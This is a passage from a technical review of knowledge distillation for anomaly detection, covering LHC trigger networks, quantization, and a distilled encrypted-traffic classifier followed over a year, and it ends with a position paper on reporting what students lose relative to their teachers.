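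where the last term accounts for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Suppose a single measurement has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the flow has learned $z = (x-10)/2$. The density at $x=10$ is then $0.399/2$, and the anomaly score $-\log p(x)$ is 1.6. At $x=16$ the score is 6.1.

The real flow has 57 inputs: the momentum and direction of up to four muons, four electrons and ten jets (sprays of particles), plus the momentum that appears to be missing. It transforms them in eight steps. Each step leaves half of the inputs unchanged and uses them to calculate how to scale and shift the others, which makes the step easy to reverse. The networks that calculate these scales and shifts have about 2.6 million parameters in total and train on 2.8 million simulated ordinary collisions.

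The student has two layers of 64 units and 7,937 parameters, about 325 times fewer. It does not learn $-\log p(x)$ directly. Let $k$ be the number of the $N$ training collisions that score lower than the one in question. The target is

$$s = -\log_{10}\left(1-\frac{\min(k,\,N-1)+1}{N+1}\right).$$

A collision that scores higher than half of the others has a target of 0.3. A collision in the top thousandth has a target of at least 3, and one in the top hundred-thousandth at least 5, so each extra point makes a collision ten times rarer. A simple percentile would put these two thresholds at 0.999 and 0.99999, which a small network could easily fail to distinguish. The transformation preserves the ranking, except that every collision more unusual than any in the training set gets the maximum of 6.45.

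High targets are still rare on the stretched scale. Of the 2.8 million training collisions, about 2,800 have targets above 3 and only 28 have targets above 5. Training therefore hardly penalizes errors in the range that matters most for a trigger. The student minimizes the average absolute error, and underestimating all 28 by two points would raise that average by just 0.00002.

The student's errors vary more at high scores. On average, its scores still follow the teacher's, even for simulated new particles absent from its training. But for those particles, the differences have a longer tail on the side where the teacher's score is higher than the student's. Some of the collisions that the teacher rates as most unusual therefore get a much lower score from the student, and the student is most likely to miss these.

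Two other studies give rare collisions more weight in training. *Distilling Normalizing Flows for Real-Time Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (Tahseen, Clarke Hall and colleagues, 2026) makes the weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(x)}$, so a collision 10,000 times less probable counts 100 times as much. *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (Bollhalder, Canelli and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the first flow study, multiplies the weight by ten for each point of $s$ between 3 and 5. Unlike outlier exposure, these methods do not require training the student on simulated new particles, so they do not steer it towards any particular kind.

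### Teacher and student, signal by signal

Abson and colleagues tested the student on four hypothetical particles. One is a neutral particle that decays to four leptons, and another decays to two taus. The third is a charged particle that decays to a tau and a neutrino, and the last is a leptoquark, which decays to a bottom quark and a tau. The teacher's value comes first in each cell, then the student's, all in percent:

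| Signal | AUROC | Recall at 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leptons | 90.78 / 90.66 | 40.52 / 37.01 | 12.91 / 12.45 | 8.54 / 7.52 | 4.07 / 3.10 |
| Charged particle | 89.38 / 89.33 | 20.66 / 20.98 | 2.70 / 2.70 | 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Leptoquark | 86.14 / 86.09 | 13.52 / 13.53 | 1.66 / 1.57 | 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Two taus | 73.99 / 74.00 | 11.13 / 11.26 | 2.75 / 2.70 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

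The teacher's and student's AUROCs differ by at most about 0.1 points. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the student's recall is lower on three signals and equal on the fourth. This difference could be due to chance, because each model uses one threshold for all four signals, and that threshold depends on only about 20 ordinary collisions. If the student's threshold is slightly too high by chance, its recall drops on every signal at once.

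The student's loss on the four-lepton signal is the most likely to be real, because its recall is lower than the teacher's at all four rates. At 1 in 10,000, where about 200 collisions set the threshold, the student catches 12% fewer of these events than the teacher. This gap of 1.0 points is somewhat larger than the typical variation between seeds, which is 0.7 for the teacher and 0.5 for the student. The gap is also 1.0 points at 1 in 100,000, but retraining alone could produce a gap that large at this rate, as noted earlier.

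These losses are small compared with what both models miss. At 1 in 100,000, the teacher and student each miss more than 99.9% of the events from three of the four signals, but a recall of 0.05% is still 50 times that of a random selection of the same size. The two-tau signal has by far the lowest AUROC because its events look more like ordinary collisions. Better distillation can't recover the events the teacher misses, since a student that copied the teacher perfectly would miss them too.

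The choice of teacher may affect what a detector misses more than distillation does. The flow that Tahseen and colleagues trained has an AUROC of 90% on the four-lepton signal, close to the 90.8% in the table for Abson and colleagues' teacher. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it detects 1.5% of those events, against 4.07% for the other teacher. On the two-tau signal it detects more, 0.10% against 0.07%. The groups used different test samples, and recall is noisy at such a low false-positive rate, but the difference between the two teachers on the four-lepton signal is much larger than the difference between Abson and colleagues' teacher and their student. The student that Tahseen and colleagues built from decision trees detects 1.1% of the four-lepton events, about a quarter fewer than its teacher, and loses little or nothing on the other three signals.

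### Fewer bits

The student still calculates in 32-bit floating point, which takes up too much of the chip. Abson and colleagues retrained it at several lower precisions, keeping the inputs and the final score at 16 bits:

| Bits for weights and activations | Loss of AUROC (points) | Look-up tables | Time per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | at most 0.06 | 54,740 | 52 ns |
| 4 | at most 0.4 | 20,954 | 27 ns |
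| 3 | 1.2 to 2.3 | 15,720 | 27 ns |
| 2 | 9 to 15 | – | – |
| 1 | detection fails | – | – |

With 3 bits, the values passed between layers can only be whole numbers from 0 to 7. With 1 bit, the network gives every collision the same score. Using few bits is tempting because the 4-bit version needs less than half the logic of the 8-bit one. At 16 bits, the circuit was too congested for the design software to connect.

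Reducing precision to 8 bits also caused no substantial loss of recall. On the four-lepton signal, recall was 8.56% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 7.52% at full precision. The published results for 4 and 3 bits give only AUROC, so an operator can't use the small loss in AUROC at 4 bits to estimate how many detections the trigger would lose.

How misleading AUROC can be here is clear from another version of the student, for which Abson and colleagues used HGQ, the method that learns a number of bits for each weight. It removed 93% of the weights and left about 540. On the four-lepton signal, AUROC dropped by 1.2 points, no more than the smallest loss in the 3-bit row. Recall at 1 in 10,000 changed as follows:

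| Signal | Full precision | 8 bits | Bits learned per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four leptons | 7.52% | 8.56% | 0.62% |
| Charged particle | 0.29% | 0.27% | 0.56% |
| Leptoquark | 0.19% | 0.20% | 0.24% |
| Two taus | 0.41% | 0.39% | 0.55% |

The HGQ student detects more collisions than the full-precision student for three signals, but 92% fewer for the fourth. This is a blind spot in the sense used here, and random error in the threshold can't explain it. A threshold based on 200 collisions is uncertain by only about 7%, and one set too high would have lowered recall on the other three signals too. The comparison covers only one HGQ network, so it is unknown how often other seeds would give the same result.

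At 1 in 1,000, this student still catches 10.78% of the four-lepton events, close to the 12.45% at full precision. It still gives them high scores, but almost none reach the higher threshold. One possible cause is that the largest values in the network exceeded the maximum of their number format and were cut off there. Bollhalder and colleagues saw this when they chose a number format for their own student. With too few bits for the whole-number part, the most anomalous events reached the limit, and recall at very low false-positive rates dropped while AUROC stayed the same. Another possible cause is that compression removed the weights that responded to extra leptons, like the small weight for oil stains in the factory example. Abson and colleagues tested neither explanation. They recommend the 8-bit version and keep the HGQ version for cases where using less hardware matters most.

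Tahseen and colleagues also used HGQ on one of their students, a small neural network. Its AUROC on the four-lepton signal is within about a point of the teacher's, but at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 it detects 0.58% of the signal events, compared with the teacher's 1.5%. Distillation and quantization both contributed to this result, so it is not an independent confirmation, though the loss is on the same signal.

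### Similar recall from different collisions

Bollhalder and colleagues used the same teacher as Abson and colleagues but replaced the student network with a formula of 577 operations. They produced the formula by training a network made of simple mathematical functions and removing terms. Its recall on the four signals is similar to the teacher's or slightly higher at every rate, and it needs about a quarter as many look-up tables as the 8-bit student.

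They also checked whether the formula and the teacher select the same collisions, which few studies of compressed triggers do. With both set to the same false-positive rate, the formula picked this share of the ordinary collisions that the teacher picked:

| False-positive rate | Share of the teacher's selection that the formula also selects |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 56% |

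The formula and its teacher select the same number of collisions, so for each of the teacher's selections that the formula drops, it selects one that the teacher would have rejected. When each selects 1 in 10,000 collisions, they disagree on 42 of every 100 selected collisions. Their agreement also varied by 8 to 11 percentage points when the formula was retrained.

These are all ordinary simulated collisions, so no new particle was lost. But a real trigger determines which collisions physicists can study, and using the formula would leave them with a substantially different set from the teacher's. Some of that difference might also appear between two teachers trained from different seeds. Bollhalder and colleagues compared every formula with the same teacher, so their results don't show how much of the difference is due to distillation.

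They chose the formula's length by finding where the agreement stopped improving. At rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the agreement levelled off at about 500 operations, but at 1 in 100,000 it improved up to about 600. Checking only the higher rates would have made the formula too short. The search for a smaller robot monitor depended on sample anomalies, whereas this method uses only ordinary collisions. It therefore can't favour one type of anomaly, but it also can't reveal that the formula no longer detects one.

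The compression ratio alone is a poor guide to how well a student copies its teacher. In *Real-time Anomaly Detection for Liquid Argon Time Projection Chambers*, Chung, Cleeve and colleagues (2025) adapted CICADA's design to images from a neutrino detector. They cut the images into pieces of three sizes, and for each size the student was about 76 to 78 times smaller than its teacher. The correlation between student and teacher scores was 0.94 for the largest pieces, 0.51 for the medium ones and 0.42 for the smallest.

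### Truncating or distilling an autoencoder

CICADA's companion AXOL1TL avoids distillation. Like the robot's brightness monitor, it is a variational autoencoder that runs without its decoder. Its anomaly score is the sum of the squared means of its eight latent variables. Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection*, compared this truncation with distillation on the same four signals. These are some of their results for recall at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, in percent, with the average calculated from the four values:

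| Detector | Four leptons | Charged particle | Leptoquark | Two taus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autoencoder | 3.7 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Decision trees distilled from it | 2.5 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Truncated autoencoder | 1.4 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Decision trees distilled from the truncated one | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The detector in the last row has a slightly higher average than the full autoencoder, but it misses almost three quarters of the four-lepton events that the full one catches. The statistical uncertainty of each value is at most 0.5 points, so this loss is real for these particular models. Truncation caused most of it, lowering recall from 3.7% to 1.4%. The further drop to 1.0% is within the uncertainty.

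Distillation also improved some detectors. A one-layer student of a truncated autoencoder caught 2.4% of the four-lepton events, compared with 1.5% for its teacher and 1.2% for a larger, three-layer student. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a very small student can't reproduce the details of the teacher's score and learns a smoother version, which may separate anomalies better. This is plausible, but a two-layer student caught 1.6% and had a much lower AUROC than either of the other students (64.5%, against 84.7% and 78.6%), so size alone doesn't predict which student will do well.

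In a second test, the same researchers used images of jets. Jets from light quarks and gluons were normal, and jets from top quarks and from W and Z bosons were anomalies. The smallest student network performed about as well as its teacher on the three anomalies combined, but it did much worse than the teacher on W bosons, slightly worse on Z bosons and better on top quarks. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues warn against making students too small. They point out that researchers in a real search have no labelled anomalies that would reveal such a shift.

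### What four simulated signals can show

Four groups of results in this section are based on the same four particles, which have masses between 50 and 80 GeV and are lighter than a Z boson. All four decay to leptons, and every simulated collision had to contain a lepton to enter the dataset. The benchmark therefore can't show how a student would treat a new particle that produces only jets. Gandrakota adds that AXOL1TL and CICADA both tend to give higher scores to collisions with many particles or jets, so a new particle that produced few of either would probably get a low score from both detectors.

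The results are still good evidence that students can generalize, because most of them were trained without these signals and still reproduced the teacher's scores on them. But four successes don't rule out a high failure rate on other signals. If a student would fail on a share $q$ of all possible signals, and the four were a random sample, it would pass all four tests with probability $(1-q)^4$. This is 24% for $q = 0.3$ and falls below 5% only when $q$ exceeds about 0.53, so passing all four would be compatible with failing on half of all signals. The true uncertainty is greater, because the four signals are similar to one another and are not a random sample.

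Researchers have also used the signals to make some of the choices that the signals are supposed to test. Abson and colleagues selected the HGQ setting with the best AUROC averaged over these signals, but that setting missed nearly all four-lepton events at low false-positive rates. They noticed because the benchmark included a particle that decays to four leptons. If it had contained only the other three signals, recall at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would have gone up on every signal, and the HGQ student would have looked like an improvement.

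Anyone can check which inputs Bollhalder and colleagues' formula uses by reading it, without simulating a signal. It uses 30 of the 57 available inputs. Of the other 27, one is always zero and most of the rest are angles. If collisions that produced a new particle differed from ordinary ones only in those 27 inputs, the formula would give them ordinary scores, and no threshold could separate them.

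## A distilled traffic classifier followed over a year

The LHC studies mostly compare a student with its own teacher, so they can't show whether the student copied that teacher's particular judgments or would have made similar ones anyway. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers over One Year* (Abbasi, 2026) tests this by distilling the same small network from two teachers. Both teachers are classifiers, so the students learn class probabilities, whereas the LHC students learn an anomaly score directly.

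Abbasi's study is a single-author preprint from September 2026. He wrote down ten predictions and fixed his analysis before computing any results on the test data. The preprint is inconsistent about whether he posted the formal registration before or after computing those results, so the best evidence that the plan came first is the dated history of his public code.

### Services absent from training

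TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, hides the content of a connection but not the size, direction and timing of its packets. These patterns differ enough between services for a classifier to guess which one a connection belongs to. Abbasi used traffic recorded on the Czech national research network throughout 2022, and trained his classifiers on 102 services. When a connection belongs to any other service, the classifier should raise an alarm instead of choosing one of its 102 labels.

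Almost every service in the dataset was present all year, so Abbasi simulated new ones by leaving 19 services out of training. Eleven of these are far unknowns, whose whole category (search or social media) is missing from the training data. The other eight are near unknowns, which belong to a category that other services in the training data represent. He used different services as unknowns while designing the experiment, so he couldn't tune it to the 19 in the test.

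His main anomaly score is the energy score. With raw outputs $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for the $K$ known classes, it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}.$$

The energy score is high when all the raw outputs are low, meaning the input resembles none of the classes. Suppose one connection gives raw outputs of 8, 4 and 0 and another gives 3, −1 and −5. The classifier is 98.2% confident in its top class in both cases, because probabilities depend only on the differences between outputs. The energy scores are −8.02 and −3.02, so the second connection counts as much more unusual. Abbasi also tested the simpler score based on confidence in the top class.

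He repeated the experiment at three points in the year. Each time he trained on four weeks of traffic, used the next week for validation, and tested on the windows that followed, each up to four weeks long. This gave 18 test windows, the last of them 35 weeks after training.

### Two teachers and a student without one

Teacher A averages the outputs of five networks with 2.26 million parameters each. Teacher B is a single, wider network with 10.3 million parameters. The two teachers' macro-F1 on the validation weeks differed by at most 0.2 points. The student has 101,190 parameters, 112 times fewer than Teacher A. It classifies a connection in 0.08 milliseconds on one thread of a laptop processor, 230 times faster than Teacher A.

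Abbasi compared how the models rank connections by energy score. He used the Spearman correlation $r$, which is 1 when two models produce the same ranking. Comparing a student's correlation with each teacher isn't enough, because even a student trained directly on the labels, without a teacher, correlated more strongly with A (0.749) than with B (0.707). Abbasi attributes this to A being an average of five networks, which makes its scores more typical. He therefore subtracted the direct student's preference. For a student $S_B$ distilled from B and a direct student $D$, the shift is

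$$\big[r(S_B,B)-r(S_B,A)\big] - \big[r(D,B)-r(D,A)\big].$$

The second bracket is −0.042 and the shift for B's student was 0.026, so the first bracket is about −0.016. B's student still ranked connections more like A than like B, but less so than it would have without distillation. In this teacher-swap control, only the teacher changes while the architecture and training data stay the same, so a student's shift toward its own teacher's rankings must come from distillation.

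The results of the ten tests, after a correction for testing ten predictions at once, were:

| Prediction | Measured effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At temperature 4, a student's ranking shifts towards its own teacher's | +0.007 (A's student), +0.026 (B's student) | Supported |
| Distillation at temperature 1 beats two controls without a teacher, by energy score | AUROC +0.021 and 0.000 | Not supported |
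| The same, by top-class confidence | AUROC +0.006 and −0.002 | Not supported |
| The teacher's lead in detecting unknowns grows over time, by energy score | −0.0004 AUROC per week | Reversed |
| The same, by top-class confidence | −0.0003 AUROC per week | Reversed |
| A distilled student relies on a visible shortcut more than a direct student does | −0.032 macro-F1 | Not supported |
| A teacher that relies on a shortcut makes its student over-confident | +0.0086 calibration error | Supported |
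| Such a teacher makes its student worse at detecting unknowns | AUROC +0.020 (better) | Reversed |
| Copying the spread of an ensemble's predictions beats copying their average, by energy score | AUROC −0.092 | Not supported |
| The same, by top-class confidence | AUROC −0.008 | Not supported |

The two controls in the second and third rows are label smoothing and a direct student with temperature scaling. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly across all classes. At Abbasi's setting of 0.05, the target is 95.05% for the correct service and 0.05% for each of the other 101. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw outputs by one number, chosen on validation data, to make its confidence more accurate.

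Label smoothing is a useful control because distillation also softens the training labels, and softer labels alone can change a student. If a student trained on smoothed labels does as well as a distilled one, the benefit didn't require a teacher. For the prediction to hold, distillation also had to give better probability estimates than both controls. Its estimates were slightly better than the direct student's but worse than those from label smoothing.

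The last two rows test an idea from Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*. If two networks both give a pair of classes 50% each, the input is ambiguous. If one network gives the first class 100% and the other gives the second class 100%, the average is the same, but the disagreement suggests an unfamiliar input. A student that copies only the average can't learn this difference, so Malinin and colleagues trained theirs to predict the spread as well. They report better OOD detection than with ordinary distillation on three image datasets. In Abbasi's study, the student trained this way was the worst detector by energy score. He used a different version of the method because the original was unstable with 102 classes, and the five networks in his ensemble rarely disagreed, so their spread gave the student little to learn.

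### What passes through at temperature 4

Abbasi chose the temperature by validation accuracy, and the best value was 1. At that temperature, neither student shifted measurably towards its teacher (+0.001 and 0.000). The teachers are about 96% accurate and usually very confident, so their probabilities at temperature 1 contain little information beyond the label. A higher temperature gives the student more information about the unlikely classes.

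Temperature 4 is a conventional choice, and Abbasi added it to the plan after the validation data showed that distillation at temperature 1 transferred nothing specific to the teacher. Temperature 4 lowered the macro-F1 of A's student by 1.6 points. An engineer who tunes distillation only for accuracy, as is common, could therefore end up with a student much like one trained without a teacher.

The shifts at temperature 4 are small, and the evidence is much stronger for B's student than for A's. The shift of B's student was positive in all 18 windows, while that of A's student was indistinguishable from zero in the nine windows after the first training period. To judge the size of the shifts, Abbasi measured how much a direct student's correlation differs between two of the five networks in Teacher A, where any preference is due to chance. The median difference was 0.006, close to the 0.007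 shift of A's student, and the 95th percentile was 0.016. However, the two quantities aren't fully comparable, because the shift already has the direct student's preference subtracted.

Exploratory tests that Abbasi added after seeing the main results give stronger evidence. He distilled students from two of the five networks, which differ only in their seed, and each student shifted towards its own teacher, by 0.022 and 0.019. A transformer's student shifted towards the transformer by 0.043, relative to Teacher A. When a student learned only Teacher A's top labels, without the probabilities, the shift was 0.0000. The students therefore seem to learn something specific to one trained network from its soft probabilities.

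### Whether the teacher's blind spot came with them

A student that copies a teacher's ranking might also copy its mistakes. Both teachers were worse than the direct student at detecting near unknowns, and Abbasi reports that A's student became worse at this too. These are the AUROCs by energy score:

| Model | Macro-F1 | All unknowns | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
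| Teacher B | 0.855 | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.848 |
| Direct student | 0.806 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Distilled from A, temperature 4 | 0.790 | 0.809 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Label smoothing, no teacher | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.795 | 0.816 |

The student distilled from A at temperature 1 had an AUROC within 0.002 of the direct student's on both kinds of unknown. The student distilled at temperature 4 had an AUROC about 0.058 lower on near unknowns. Abbasi concludes that a student that reproduces its teacher's score pattern also inherits the teacher's weakness.

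His own control suggests instead that soft labels alone could account for most of the loss, since label smoothing lowered the AUROC on near unknowns by 0.051 without any teacher. The distilled student also did worse than its teacher on near unknowns. On far unknowns, Teacher A is slightly better than the direct student, so copying it should have helped, but distillation lowered the student's AUROC from 0.833 to 0.812. On both kinds of unknown, the distilled student's results are closer to those from label smoothing than to its teacher's.

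A better test would apply the teacher swap to near unknowns. Teacher B is worse than Teacher A at detecting them, so if students inherit this weakness, B's student should also do worse than A's. Abbasi doesn't report separate results on near and far unknowns for B's student. Without that comparison, there is good evidence that score patterns transfer but only weak evidence that this blind spot does.

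The average over all unknowns also hides part of the difference between the models. Teacher A's AUROC is 0.041 lower than the direct student's on near unknowns but almost the same over all unknowns. The values in the table imply that near unknowns make up only about an eighth of the unknown connections, so they have little effect on the average.

### Thirty-five weeks of drift

Network traffic changes as services update their software, so a classifier gets worse after training. Abbasi expected the compressed student to lose its ability to detect unknowns faster than Teacher A. For the models trained earliest in the year, the opposite happened:

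| Weeks since training | Teacher A, AUROC | Student, AUROC | Student, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.869 | 0.854 | 0.902 |
| 11.5 | 0.841 | 0.846 | 0.848 |
| 19.5 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.747 |
| 35.3 | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.687 |

The student overtook Teacher A after about three months. It also overtook the teacher in one of the other two repetitions, but in the third the teacher stayed ahead throughout, by 0.002 to 0.009. Averaged over all 18 windows, Teacher A was ahead by 0.001, with a confidence interval that includes zero. There is better evidence that the teacher's lead shrank, by 0.0004 per week. Even that is less certain than the interval suggests, because 15 of the 18 windows share at least one week with a window from another repetition.

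The student in this comparison learned at temperature 1, where distillation had almost no effect, so the result is about small and large networks and reveals little about distillation. Abbasi also checked whether averaging five networks had caused the ensemble's faster decline. By energy score, the individual networks lost an average of 0.00285 per week, the same as the ensemble, which rules that out. He suggests that a large network learns more of the temporary patterns in its training weeks and loses more when they disappear, but he didn't test this.

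The student's advantage also depends on how the operator calculates the anomaly score. Teacher A led the student by about 0.026 AUROC for the first thirty weeks when scored by top-class confidence, and by 0.011 in the last window. The label-smoothing student, also a small network, fell further behind Teacher A over the year, with the gap by energy score growing from 0.013 to 0.027. All these gaps are small compared with the decline the models share. The student in the table lost 0.061 AUROC and more than 21 points of macro-F1, so by the end of the year retraining would have mattered far more than the choice between teacher and student.

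### A planted shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Abbasi planted one by adding an input with eight possible values, each shared by 12 or 13 of the 102 services. During training it had the value that belongs to the connection's service in a chosen share of cases, and was random in the rest. To measure how much a model relied on the shortcut, he compared its macro-F1 when the added input was right with its macro-F1 when it was wrong:

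| Share of cases in which the shortcut was reliable | Teacher | Direct student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

The teacher is a single network of about 2.3 million parameters. At 50% and 90%, both students relied on the shortcut almost twice as much as the teacher did, and distillation made little difference. Abbasi attributes this to the students' size. That is plausible, but the experiment compares only one student size with one teacher size, and the networks also differ in design and length of training.

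Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, report a related problem in language models. Their students fell further behind the teacher on shifted data than on ordinary test data, which they attribute partly to shortcuts in the data used for distillation. One student judged whether one sentence follows from another with 82.0% accuracy on the usual test, but only 52.3% on a test designed to defeat shortcuts. Training on paraphrases raised the second figure to 61.0%, and giving more weight to examples where the teacher's answers stayed the same across paraphrases raised it to 61.5%. Because their main comparison includes only distilled students, they can't separate the effects of distillation and small size. In Abbasi's experiment, size seems to matter more.

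Abbasi then trained some teachers with a reliable shortcut and others without one, and hid the shortcut from the students, which received only the teachers' soft probabilities. Students of the shortcut-trained teachers had an expected calibration error 0.0086 higher than the other students. This error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on a group of connections and right on 85% of them, the gap for that group is 0.05. The increase is small, but it supports the prediction that a teacher can pass on over-confidence without passing on the feature that caused it.

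Contrary to the prediction, the same students detected unknowns slightly better, with an AUROC 0.020 higher. A model can be overconfident on everything and still rank unfamiliar connections correctly, so an engineer can't infer how well it detects unknowns from its overconfidence, or the reverse. This experiment used three seeds and only one training period with its validation week.

### An advantage that the energy score misses

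By energy score, Teacher A and the direct student had practically the same AUROC. That makes the negative results for distillation hard to interpret, because a student can't acquire an advantage that its teacher doesn't have. In an exploratory analysis, Abbasi therefore looked for unknowns in the features that reach a network's last layer instead of in its final outputs. If $u$ is the list of features for a connection, $\mu_c$ their mean for service $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance within services, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest service is

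$$M(x) = \min_c\,(u-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(u-\mu_c).$$

This measures each deviation relative to how much the features normally vary. For a single feature, a deviation of 2 counts as 16 if its usual standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 if it is 4. No retraining was necessary, and the results changed considerably. The table gives each model's AUROC minus the direct student's, and the last two rows combine differences that he reports separately:

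| Model | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.000 | +0.073 |
| Distilled from A, temperature 1 | about 0 | −0.003 |
| Distilled from A, temperature 4 | −0.026 | +0.076 |
| Label smoothing, no teacher | −0.021 | +0.087 |
| Trained on the ensemble's spread | −0.093 | +0.074 |

The student distilled at temperature 4 is a worse detector than the direct student by the energy score but a better one by the feature-based score, although its weights don't change between the two tests. An engineer who used only the energy score would reject it, even though its features separate unknown traffic well. The student trained on the ensemble's spread changed most between the two scores. Abbasi suggests that its training distorted the overall size of the raw outputs, which determines the energy score, but left the features intact.

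Label smoothing, which uses no teacher, did better than distillation at temperature 4 by 0.011, and the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. So although the distilled student appeared to acquire all of its teacher's advantage, its improvement may come from soft labels in general. The teacher's 0.073 is only a rough figure, because Mahalanobis distances aren't directly comparable between networks with different numbers of features. The teachers have 600 or 1,200 features and the students have 128, so comparisons between students don't have this problem.

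Abbasi also tried training a student to match the similarities between one teacher network's features. The gain by Mahalanobis distance was only 0.014, with an interval that includes zero. He used a single untuned setting, so the result is weak evidence against the approach.

The AUROC may also understate the teacher's advantage. With a threshold that flags 5% of known connections, Teacher A catches 37.4% of the unknown ones and the direct student 32.6%. Abbasi doesn't say which score these figures use. It is probably the energy score, because the student trained on the ensemble's spread catches only 22.0%, and energy is the only score by which it did so badly. If so, the teacher has an advantage by energy score at a threshold closer to what an operator might use, even though the AUROCs are almost equal.

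Abbasi saved the confidence scores in 16 bits, which can't represent a probability between 0.9995 and 1. As a result, 48% of Teacher B's scores and 20% of the direct student's became exactly 1. The ties lowered the AUROC most for the most confident models, so he recalculated the affected results at full precision, but none of the ten outcomes changed.

### Earlier findings on detection in students

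In an earlier study, *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) distilled image classifiers into students of the same architecture. Teacher and student had similar AUROCs on every set of unfamiliar images. When the teachers were given outlier exposure, the training on unrelated images that Pol and colleagues also used, the students' detection changed with their teachers', although the students saw only ordinary images. In one test, a student with a different architecture and half as many parameters had AUROCs at most 0.2 points below its teacher's on four sets of images and 9 points above it on the fifth.

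These teachers differed in what they could detect, so Lee and Cheon effectively changed the teacher and saw the student change too. This is stronger evidence that detection ability transfers than anything in Abbasi's study, where the energy score showed no overall difference between the teacher and the direct student. Lee and Cheon's students were also much larger relative to their teachers, and the unfamiliar images came from different datasets, whereas Abbasi's unknowns were other web services.

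The two studies differ on label smoothing. Lee and Cheon found that it always made OOD detection worse, and that more smoothing did more harm. Abbasi found the same when he used the energy score, but the label-smoothing student was the best detector of all when he used Mahalanobis distance. He suggests that the difference may come from the type of data, the number of classes and how far the unknowns are from the training data. The choice of score may matter too, since in his results the harm appears only when the score is computed from the network's final outputs.

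Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, also found that the effect of distillation depends on the score. They compared five image classifiers with distilled versions of the same architectures, so no compression was involved. The distilled versions were better at detection by top-class confidence. Detection by distance to similar training images improved by 26.95% in one distilled network and got worse by 8.96% in another. They counted an error whenever the detector rejected an image the classifier had labelled correctly or accepted one it had labelled wrongly, so their percentages aren't comparable with AUROC.

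### The retention assumption

Most studies of distillation report only how much of the teacher's main score the student keeps. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a position paper, argues that this relies on an unstated assumption. If $m$ is the main score and $c_i$ is some other ability that matters in use, the retention assumption is that

$$m(S)\approx m(T) \;\Rightarrow\; c_i(S)\approx c_i(T)$$

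for a student $S$ and its teacher $T$. Training matches only some of the teacher's outputs on some inputs, so nothing guarantees that other abilities survive. Wang therefore describes distillation as a lossy projection: objects of different shapes can cast the same shadow.

To measure a loss, a researcher chooses an ability $c$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{D}_c$ on which it matters, an observable sign of it $\phi_c$, and a measure of difference $d_c$:

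$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\big[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\big)\big].$$

For the traffic classifier, $\mathcal{D}_c$ could be connections to near unknowns and $\phi_c$ the energy score. Wang draws on earlier research to list nine kinds of loss that a main score can miss:

| Kind of loss | What the student may lose |
|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The teacher's probabilities for less likely answers |
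| Representation and relations | Internal features and the relations between them |
| Capability boundary | Reliability on unusual inputs, attacks or particular groups |
| Privacy and memorization | Protection against leaks of training data |
| Calibration and abstention | Accurate confidence, and declining to answer when unsure |
| Process and stability | Sound reasoning and recovery from its own errors |
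| Grounding and provenance | Careful choice and citation of evidence |
| Safety boundary | The line between requests to refuse and requests to answer |
| Long tail and diversity | Rare cases and minority patterns |

Wang proposes a short Distillation Loss Statement rather than asking every study to measure all nine abilities. In it, researchers should give the intended use and the main score, name the other abilities that matter, and describe how they tested them. They should also list the losses they found or didn't measure and explain why the remaining losses are acceptable. Wang sets no numerical limits because a loss that is harmless in one use may be dangerous in another.

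One objection is that distillation always loses something because it is meant to produce a smaller model. Wang replies that expected losses must still be reported if they matter in use. Other objections concern the work of measuring so much and the difficulty of doing it when researchers can see only a teacher's answers. Wang accepts a brief statement for low-risk uses. When only the answers are visible, he suggests testing whatever behaviour can be observed and stating what can't.

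He also concedes that a difference from the teacher can be an improvement, as it was for the traffic classifier. The direct student detected near unknowns better than Teacher A, with an AUROC of 0.846 against 0.805. If a distilled student scored 0.805, comparing it only with the teacher would show no loss, even though the same network does better when trained without a teacher. A loss statement for a detector should therefore also include results for a directly trained student of the same size.

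## Factory inspection, where the student's failure to imitate is the alarm

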